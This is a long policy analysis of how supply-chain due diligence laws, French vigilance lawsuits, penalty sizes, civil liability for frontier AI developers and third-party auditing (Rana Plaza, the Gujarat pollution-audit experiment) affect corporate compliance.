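Business groups' case for cutting the rules is reasonable, at least in part. In the Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, 17 trade associations say that companies in Germany face detailed duties and documentation requirements that most of their European competitors will never have. They say the German bill doesn't help them, because it removes reports and penalties but leaves the underlying work in place, and they want the whole law suspended. The largest companies also have the most leverage over suppliers and the staff to use it. The evidence that these laws reduce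 abuse is weak, so a legislator could doubt whether extending them to a machine-tool maker with 1,200 employees is worth the cost.

*Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (2025), published by the German development ministry (BMZ), cites a JARO Institute survey in which only 8% of respondents saw a need to reduce due diligence duties. Companies that answer such surveys may care more about the subject than most, and those that have already paid for a compliance system have a reason to want their competitors to need one.

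According to Pitz, the European Ombudswoman found maladministration in how the Commission prepared the proposal, because it had broken its own standards for evidence and consultation. Pitz and Taylor Wessing disagree about what the directive allows Germany to do next. The directive contains a clause meant to stop states from using it to justify weakening existing protection, and Pitz argues that exempting thousands of companies would breach that clause. Taylor Wessing reads the directive as forbidding national rules stricter than the European ones, which would oblige Germany to weaken its own. Both readings have some support in the text, and a court may have to decide between them.

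### When companies keep their promises

German enforcement has lost both penalties and inspectors, and an American study of air pollution helps to judge which loss matters more. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had signed up to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these plants later complied better and which had only made a promise.

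Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through, even though these are the plants regulators most want to reform.

The second result does not clearly support the German approach of more dialogue and fewer fines. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement, and the cooperative plants in their study did well where inspectors kept coming. Germany reduced both the threat of fines and the inspections. The study would lend its approach some support if it had given up most of the fines but kept 84 people checking companies.

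Clean air inspectors can visit a plant, however, while BAFA's staff can't easily visit a mine in Mexico. The American plants also made their commitments voluntarily, whereas due diligence laws impose them. The results are correlations, so the plants that regulators watched most closely may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. The finding about surveillance still fits the fall in citations at American mines, which inspectors visit regularly.

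Frontier AI developers resemble the American plants in that the largest developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep commitments of this kind. Close inspection also made companies more likely to keep their commitments, but it is weaker for AI developers, especially in California, where the state can't inspect a model.

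### How large are the penalties?

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law follows the same template and also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The EU's AI Act bases the maximum penalty on the company's size, as the European due diligence laws do.

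The table shows the ceilings for a company with yearly revenue of 3 billion (dollars or euros, depending on the law) and enough employees for the due diligence laws to apply.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For revenue of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Supply Chain Act | 2% of average yearly turnover for some breaches, if turnover is above €400 million | €60 million |
| EU due diligence directive (2026 version) | At most 3% of worldwide turnover | €90 million |
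| UK Modern Slavery Act | None, unless the company defies a court order | No fixed limit |
| Australia's Modern Slavery Act | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €90 million |

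For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of having to pay the full amount, the expected cost of a violation is

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

Such a company earns about $9.6 million a week. If it delays a model to follow its framework and loses just 2% of one week's revenue, that loss is about $190,000, nearly twice the expected penalty.

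The maximum fine also limits what better detection can achieve. Suppose a proper test of a model's biological capabilities costs $2 million. Even if California caught every violation, a company that skipped the test would pay $1 million and save the other million. With a maximum of €45 million, and treating dollars and euros as equal, a 4.4% chance of receiving the maximum fine would make the test worth paying for (2 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.044). Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher in practice.

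The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A developer that omits three of the ten required matters from its framework, then releases two models without following it, might have committed one violation, five, or more. At $1 million per violation, the difference is noticeable but still small for a company of this size.

A fine is only part of what enforcement costs. The company also pays lawyers and loses its engineers' time as soon as an investigation begins, whether or not it has done anything wrong, and a published finding may drive away customers. A fuller estimate is

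expected cost = q × I + p × (F + R),

where q is the chance of an investigation, I is what the investigation costs the company, p is the chance of a public finding against it, F is the fine and R is the business it loses as a result. Take q = 20%, I = $3 million, p = 10%, F = $1 million and R = $5 million, or 1% of revenue. The expected cost is then $600,000 + $600,000 = $1.2 million, of which the fine accounts for $100,000. These numbers are invented, but a company that sells to banks and hospitals could easily lose more than 1% of its revenue over a finding that it lied about safety.

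On these assumptions, tripling the fine would add $200,000, while doubling both the chance of an investigation and the chance of a finding would add $1.2 million. A small penalty can therefore matter a good deal if an investigation is likely. Even a large penalty, such as the fines of up to 2% of turnover that German law has allowed throughout, matters little if nobody is likely to investigate.

A finding can damage a company's reputation only if people hear about it, as the response to California's supply chain act suggests. BAFA publishes little about individual cases, so most German companies had little to fear from publicity. Developers' reports to the state under SB 53 are confidential, but a civil action by the attorney general would normally be public. The allegations in the complaint may then hurt a company's reputation more than the million-dollar penalty does.

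## What have lawsuits and civil liability added?

Lawsuits have forced a few French companies to fill gaps in their vigilance plans, and one to pay damages to six workers. The cases took years, the damages were small, and no court has told a company how much harm it must prevent. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't let private claimants sue for such corrections or damages. Someone harmed by a model would have to rely on older law, mainly negligence and product liability. That law deters a developer only up to the amount it can afford to pay.

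### Two ways to sue under the French law

The French law lets claimants seek either an order or damages. Both provisions appear in *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), a press summary from the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, the court that hears all cases under the law.

To get an order, the claimant first sends the company a formal notice of what is wrong. If the company hasn't complied within three months, anyone with a legitimate interest can ask the court to make it comply, if necessary with a penalty for each day of delay. The claimant must show that the plan lacks something the law requires or that the company isn't carrying out the plan, but doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt.

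To get damages, the claimant must prove a breach, a personal harm and a causal link between them. The full Yves Rocher judgment, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Décision du 12 mars 2026* (2026), restates the 2017 holding of France's Constitutional Council that this link must be direct. A parent company is liable for its own lack of vigilance, but not automatically for what a subsidiary or supplier did.

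In the example of the garment factory with a locked fire exit, a union could seek a court order before any fire, on the ground that the buyer's plan ignores fire risks at its suppliers. After a fire, the injured workers would have to prove that a proper plan would have led to the exit being unlocked. That is much harder, because the factory manager locked it and the buyer may never have known.

Few people have tried either route. Gérard-Rodriguez (2025), in *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law*, counts 30 formal notices and 13 lawsuits made public between 2017 and 2024, when the law covered about 280 companies. Much of the early litigation was about procedure. The law referred only to "the competent jurisdiction", and lawyers argued about which court that was until parliament chose the Paris court in December 2021. One case, about an oil project in Uganda, failed because the claims differed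 too much from those in the formal notice. Another failed because the claimants had sued the wrong company in the Suez group. Since an appeal court ruling in 2024, a lawsuit no longer has to match the formal notice exactly.

Simmons & Simmons' litigation tracker, *French Duty of Vigilance* (2026), listed 16 cases in March 2026, ten of them still pending. Some companies change their plans without a judgment. Idemia, which sells biometric technology, agreed to amend its plan a year after Kenyan and international groups sued it.

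### La Poste: how precise a risk map must be

La Poste, the French postal company, has almost 250,000 staff and uses many subcontractors. The postal union SUD PTT alleged that one of them was using undeclared labour at a branch near Paris. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023), the union sent three formal notices starting in July 2020 and sued in December 2021. It wanted La Poste to produce a precise risk map and a list of suppliers, and to take specific action such as ending contracts with subcontractors that used undeclared labour, with a penalty of €50,000 a day for failing to comply. La Poste replied that the law didn't oblige it to publish a complete map and that its supplier list was a trade secret.

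In December 2023 the court ordered La Poste to complete four of the five parts of its plan: the risk map, the procedures for assessing subcontractors, the alert system and the monitoring. The court refused to order specific measures against undeclared labour.

The appeal court upheld the order in June 2025. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12 de la cour d'appel* (2025) says that a company need not publish every risk, but its risk map must highlight the most serious and most likely ones, and La Poste's was too general to do so. Linklaters' *French Duty of Vigilance Law* adds that the map can be a summary if it is precise, and that it must show the risks separately from the measures the company is taking against them. On that reading, a company can't leave forced labour off its list of serious risks simply because it has a code of conduct against it.

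The poor risk map also undermined the rest of the plan. La Poste assessed its suppliers with a questionnaire they filled in themselves, then an outside body's review of their documents, then an on-site audit. The appeal court found this process inadequate because La Poste had not first worked out which risks were the most serious. Its monitoring figures had no clear connection to the risks either. The company also couldn't prove that it had discussed the alert system with unions before designing it.

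La Poste (2025) said that by then it had carried out the parts of the order it did not contest. The lawsuit therefore changed the plan, though the union never got the order it wanted against subcontractors using undeclared labour.

Claimants have to be precise too. In February 2025 the Paris court dismissed a case against the railway company SNCF because, as Gérard-Rodriguez reports, the unions had not sufficiently identified which risks were missing from its plan.

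### Yves Rocher: the first damages

The cosmetics group Yves Rocher bought control of a Turkish manufacturer in 2012. In early 2018 a union recruited 157 of the 379 workers there, and the subsidiary responded by dismissing 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. The parent company commissioned an audit that July, and in March 2019 the subsidiary settled with 126 of the dismissed employees. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen report these details in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*.

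In March 2022 the union, two campaign groups and 34 former employees sued the parent company in Paris, and 47 more employees joined later. They asked for damages and an order to correct the group's plan. In 2024 the group sold its Turkish subsidiaries, which left little point in correcting the plan for them, and the claimants dropped the request for an order.

Turkish law would normally have applied, since the harm occurred in Turkey. The court held that the French law overrides this rule because parliament meant it to protect people abroad from the failings of French parent companies. It then found that the company had breached the law because its plans for 2017 and 2018 analysed suppliers but left out the group's own subsidiaries. Yves Rocher argued that it had started where it had the least control and planned to cover the rest later. The court accepted that companies may rank their risks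 but said they may not leave out a whole category the law covers.

Causation was the hardest part. The company argued that local managers had dismissed the workers, and that a better plan would at most have given the workers a chance of keeping their jobs. French law compensates a lost chance in proportion to its size, so if a proper plan would have had a 40% chance of preventing an €8,000 loss, the award would be €3,200 (0.4 × €8,000).

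The court awarded the full amount. Yves Rocher knew of the risk because an audit before the purchase in 2012 had described how Turkish companies obstruct unions. It could also have acted earlier, since it did act once the dismissals had begun. The court inferred that taking the risk into account would have prevented the harm.

Bright and colleagues report that legal scholars have strongly criticized this inference, with good reason. Being able to negotiate a settlement after a crisis does not mean a company could have prevented it, especially if local managers were hiding their plans, as Yves Rocher said they were. If later courts accept the inference, claimants who prove that a company overlooked a serious and foreseeable risk will also have largely proved causation.

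The damages were modest, at €88,002 in total. Of the 81 former employees, 72 had already settled for the same harm, one had won in Turkey, and two had supplied only their identity cards. The remaining six received €8,000 each, although the women had asked for €70,000 and the men for €45,000. The union received €40,000, and the two campaign groups received the one euro each that they had requested. Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* notes that the court did not explain in detail how it calculated these sums. The finding of fault probably deters a multinational more than the money does.

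### TotalEnergies: a complete plan without a target

The oil company TotalEnergies included climate change in its vigilance plan, but only for emissions from its own operations and the electricity it buys. It left out "Scope 3" emissions, which in its case come mainly from customers burning its oil and gas. Four environmental groups and the City of Paris asked the court to make the company include these emissions and to order deep cuts in production, including an end to new oil and gas fields.

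TotalEnergies had already published the missing numbers elsewhere. Its sustainability report put its Scope 3 emissions for 2024 at 342 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, against 34 million from its operations. The plan therefore covered

34 ÷ (34 + 342) ≈ 9% of the total.

In its *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026, English translation), the Paris Court of Justice reasons that anyone who extracts and sells a barrel of oil knows that someone will burn it. The company also influences the resulting emissions through its investment decisions, as it had acknowledged. The court gave the company six months to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them.

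The court refused to set a target or order production cuts. It held that parliament had left the choice of measures to the company, so a judge can't write the measures but can check that the plan contains reasonable, concrete and consistent ones that match the risk map. The court also imposed no daily penalty.

Each side therefore got part of what it wanted. On the day of the ruling, TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to limit its production and said it would supplement the plan, notably by drawing on its existing sustainability report. If the court accepts that, the company could comply largely by copying text from the report into the plan.

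A month later TotalEnergies (2026) announced an appeal. It argues that the law does not cover climate change, a view the public prosecutor shared, and that a company can't control what its customers do. The appeal does not suspend the order.

The next hearing is on 21 January 2027, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026) describes two ways the case could go. The court might check only whether the new measures meet the statute's requirements, or it might find that it can't judge them without comparing them with recognised paths for limiting warming. Making that comparison would bring the court close to setting a target after all.

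### What the courts left to the companies

In all three cases the court asked whether the plan covered what the law requires and whether its parts were consistent with each other. La Poste's checks were not based on its risks, Yves Rocher left out its subsidiaries, and TotalEnergies left out most of its emissions. The courts found these faults but let each company decide how ambitious its plan should be. A complete and consistent plan with modest aims might well have passed, although the requirement that measures be "reasonable" gives judges some room to reject a token effort.

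| Case | Formal notice | Lawsuit | First ruling on the substance | Time from notice to ruling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Poste | July 2020 | December 2021 | December 2023 | 3 years 5 months | Complete four parts of the plan |
| Yves Rocher | April 2020 | March 2022 | March 2026 | 5 years 11 months | €88,002 in damages |
| TotalEnergies | June 2019 | January 2020 | June 2026 | 7 years | Add customers' emissions and related measures |

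These times leave out appeals, which took another 18 months for La Poste. Companies publish a new plan every year, so the appeal court ruled in 2025 on a plan for 2021. Later cases should be faster now that lawyers know which court to go to, but they will still be slow compared with the yearly plans.

Much of the evidence against the companies came from their own documents. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) advises clients to keep their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and climate commitments consistent, since the court used TotalEnergies' disclosures to show that the company could manage its Scope 3 emissions. Yves Rocher's audits showed that it knew of the risk, that its subsidiary had dismissed people for joining a union, and that its plan dealt mainly with suppliers.

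Commissioning fewer audits would not be a safe way for a company to avoid liability, because the court also relied on Turkish labour inspectors and on reports from international bodies, which any company could have read. Publishing plans late can also give claimants more time to sue. Yves Rocher did not file its 2017 and 2018 plans publicly until June 2020. When it objected that five workers had missed the five-year deadline for claims, the court ruled that the five years had started only with that filing, because the workers couldn't have checked the plans earlier.

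### The EU liability rule that never took effect

The EU's 2024 due diligence directive would have required every member state to let victims sue. A company would have been liable for damage that resulted when it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm the directive covers, unless only its business partners caused the damage. The rule would also have overridden foreign law, much as the French law did in the Yves Rocher case.

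Directive (EU) 2026/470, the amending directive of February 2026, removed the common liability rule and the requirement that this rule override foreign law. Countries can still keep or create their own rules. When Yves Rocher's lawyers cited the draft amendment, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris made this point and applied the French law.

What victims can claim depends on where the parent company is based. A Turkish worker whose employer belongs to a French group can sue in Paris under French law. If the parent is German, the worker has no comparable claim, because the German supply chain act creates no new right to damages and European rules usually apply the law of the country where the harm occurred.

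Law firms disagree about whether the amending directive requires the European Commission to reconsider a common liability rule later. A review clause would at most lead to a report and a new proposal, and would not give anyone a right to sue in the meantime.

### Suing a frontier developer for negligence

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down a California hospital's computers, and patients suffer because doctors can't open medical records. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the hospital and the patients can sue the developer for negligence, as they could before the act. To win, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

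A published framework can help with the second point. Suppose the developer promised to repeat its cyberattack tests after every major upgrade but skipped them once to meet a launch date. American courts often let a jury treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though the rules don't settle the question. The framework also makes it difficult for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

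A well-known test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If the tests would have cost $2 million and reduced the chance of a $10 billion loss by one in a thousand, they were worth 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million, and skipping them was negligent. But nobody knows the probability of most catastrophic risks, and each side will hire an expert who gives a different figure.

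Violating SB 53 might also count against the developer. Under California's Evidence Code, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. Courts have not settled how this applies to SB 53. The presumption would matter little if the developer's framework were vague enough to permit what it did. A French court can fault a vigilance plan for being vague, but in a negligence case a vague promise mostly deprives the claimant of evidence.

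A developer that followed its framework would present that as evidence of care. This defence is useful but not conclusive, since American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In another case before Hand, in 1932, the court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few other owners had fitted them.

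The hospital's greatest advantage would be the power to demand documents. A claimant whose case gets past the early stages can usually obtain the emails about the launch date and the full test data, which the state doesn't automatically receive. One part of the Yves Rocher reasoning would transfer less well, because American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. They exclude this evidence so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs.

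Causation may be the greatest obstacle, because the attackers might have used several models or might have switched to another if this one had refused. A court may also decide that the developer had no duty to protect strangers from criminals, or that the hospital can't recover purely financial losses.

Early lawsuits against chatbot makers have involved a more direct link between product and harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue most of her claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and treated the app as a product for the purpose of those claims. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California over their son's suicide, alleging among other things that the company had rushed its safety testing. Both cases involved one user and a record of the conversations. A cyberattack or biological weapon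 is unlikely to leave such clear evidence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model that another company builds into its own product.

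The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the technical information. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Claimants will probably argue that the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are such requirements. A breach of the EU's Code of Practice would be weaker grounds, because signing it is voluntary.

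Under these rules the injured patients could sue, but the hospital could not, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used solely for work. It doesn't cover lost revenue. The patients would still have to show that a model with weak safeguards against criminals is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts have yet to decide whether such a model is defective.

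The developer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has excluded it. This could be important for frontier models, whose abilities sometimes surprise their developers. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to look.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and people with purely financial losses, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary liability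 law.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Even a perfect liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. If a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster by p, the disaster would cause harm H, and the company has assets A, then the safeguard is worth p × H to society. To a company that cares only about its own liability, it is worth

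p × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) means the smaller of the two.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could spend $50 million a year to remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of a $200 billion disaster. Society would gain 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year, four times the cost. The developer would save only 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year in expected damages, so accepting the risk would be cheaper. Higher damages wouldn't change its decision, since a disaster would already take all its assets.

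The problem begins only when the harm exceeds the company's assets. This developer could pay for a disaster just above SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, and the most valuable developers could, on paper, pay for much larger ones. But much of their value is expected future profit, which investors would quickly mark down after a disaster, leaving less money for victims.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and their staff presumably don't want to kill anyone. These motives may do more than liability to prevent the worst outcomes, because there might be no functioning courts left in which to sue.

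Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting a price. But SB 53 doesn't require insurance, and insurers have limited funds to pay claims. American nuclear law addresses the shortage of funds by making reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but it also caps their total liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents in which the developer's conduct could easily have led to a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for extreme risks while they can still afford to, provided that smaller accidents come first and have similar causes.

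An order like those in the French cases avoids the problem, because a claimant can seek it before anyone is hurt and the company's assets don't matter. A court that reviewed a frontier AI framework in the same way could fault a developer for ignoring the risks of internal use, or for setting a biology threshold without safeguards. The court would probably still let the developer decide how high to set the threshold. If the case took as long as the one against TotalEnergies, the developer would have replaced the model several times before the ruling.

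## When does an outside auditor correct a company's self-assessment?

An outside auditor is most likely to correct a company's self-assessment when the company can't choose or replace the auditor, when someone else repeats part of the auditor's work, and when a bad result has consequences for the company. Most audits don't meet these conditions. Auditors had inspected garment factories in Pakistan and Bangladesh less than a year before a fire and a building collapse that together killed almost 1,400 people. When an experiment in India changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false passes fell by about 80% and the plants polluted less. Similar questions apply to the yearly audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2028, but the best evidence comes from factories.

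### The auditor's conflict of interest

A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire a different auditor next year, so leniency helps auditors keep and attract clients even if nobody offers a bribe. ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by a Berlin legal group that supports victims of corporate abuse, adds that competition pushes auditors to keep their costs and effort low. A factory that wants a certificate without paying for repairs also has a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

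A false pass is worth more to the auditor than an honest fail if

d × V > c × L,

where V is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, d is how much an honest fail raises the chance of losing that client, c is the chance that someone discovers a false pass, and L is what the discovery would cost the auditor. Suppose V is $5,000 and d is 50%, so an honest fail costs the auditor $2,500 on average. If c is 2% and L is $50,000, a false pass costs only $1,000, and leniency pays. A regulator that assigns the auditors itself brings d close to zero. One that re-checks enough audits to raise c to 20% increases the expected cost of a false pass to $10,000.

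In supply chains, the buyer rather than the factory sometimes commissions the audit. This helps if the buyer wants to know the truth, but a buyer may also want its shirts on time and a clean report to show campaigners. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a critical report on the industry for the Clean Clothes Campaign, quotes an auditor who told researchers, "We go as far as the brands want us to go."

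### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, which owns the standard, gives this date in its *Q & A* (2012). The factory burned down 22 days later, killing 260 people by ECCHR's count. Bars on exits and windows stopped many from escaping. The certificate was supposed to indicate safe working conditions, so the audit should have covered this danger.

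A local subcontractor carried out the audit for RINA. RINA (2018) says that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, two months before the fire, but no longer did when the fire broke out. That is possible for a locked door, since managers often know when auditors are coming and can unlock it for the day, but it is less convincing for bars on windows. Even if RINA is right, the certificate described one visit, and buyers relied on it for much longer. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but this doesn't explain why the workers couldn't get out.

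The standard's owner investigated the subcontractor's work, arranged unannounced fire inspections at certified factories in Pakistan, and temporarily stopped issuing certificates there. RINA later refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed five garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. An Indian subsidiary of the German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012 under the rules of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of companies that buy from such factories. TÜV later said the BSCI system did not cover fire and building safety (Human Rights Watch, 2018). Bureau Veritas, which had audited another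 factory in the building, said its client, the Canadian retailer Loblaw, had not asked it to check either.

If so, neither auditor had promised that the building was sound. But according to OECD Watch, the survivors and campaign groups that filed a complaint against TÜV say its report still described the construction quality as good. Kelly and colleagues add that builders were putting illegal extra floors on Rana Plaza at the time. A buyer reading the report's description would not have known that the auditor wasn't supposed to assess the structure. The complaint also alleged that the audit missed child labour and violations of union rights, which were within its scope.

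Neither disaster proves that the conflict of interest caused the failure. The auditors may have been badly trained or short of time, or the factories may have deceived them. The German Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Final Statement of the German National Contact Point* (2018), which closed the TÜV complaint, suggested that the parties discuss whether buyers, rather than factory owners, should pay for audits. According to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, a BSCI member had commissioned the audit at Phantom Apparel, so that change might not have helped there.

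### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

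But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

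- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

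Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were especially bad for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat readings found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Real pollution doesn't cluster so neatly just below a limit, so auditors were probably inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

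Across all pollutants, the repeat readings put about 56 in every 100 readings within the limit, and the auditors reported about 85. The difference is 29 false passes per 100 readings. Under the new rules there were about 5, a reduction of

23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The pass rate they reported was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms.

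About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher, which could also be chance.

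Pollution could fall without many more plants meeting the legal limits because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, against a legal limit of 30. The standard deviation was 203, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre. A plant that went from 191 to 130 would pollute much less but still exceed the limit.

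The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect dropped to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also high.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each separately. The changes also depend on each other. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Without repeat readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing results. If repeat readings are the only change, a lenient auditor's reputation still attracts clients. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but this comes from a comparison over time, not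 a randomized one.

The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though the benefit figure is mostly guesswork. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat eventually changed its audit system in response, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with ties to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave payment to later guidelines, so plants could still pay their auditors directly.

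### Training, experience and ties to the factory

Auditors also differ in how much they notice. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory over time to control for lasting differences between factories. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

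| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, and not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Each additional training course (for the most trained team member) | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | about 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

Teams with more years of experience also recorded more violations, though each additional year added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Auditors who return to a factory may look for the same problems as last time or have become friendly with its managers. Interviews may help explain the gender result, since most garment workers are women and, according to auditors, talk more openly to other women.

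These differences are small. Changing who pays shifts the count by about half a violation per audit. That is hard to compare with the 80% fall in false passes in Gujarat, because the figures measure different things and the buyer in Short and colleagues' data still chose the audit company. The study also has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings, so better auditing has to be inferred from more recorded violations. But some teams may write up trivial faults that others ignore, and all the audits may have missed the same serious problems.

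A buyer can rotate auditors and ask for trained auditors at little cost. Managers at several audit firms said they assigned teams mainly by language and availability, and very few clients tried to influence the choice.

### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually included more than 200 brands and covered about 1,600 factories. Unlike a brand's own code of conduct, the Accord was a contract. It required brands to make sure their suppliers could afford safety repairs and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million.

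The brands paid for the inspections, but a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives ran the programme. Its engineers inspected the buildings, and the Accord published each factory's name, results and repair schedule.

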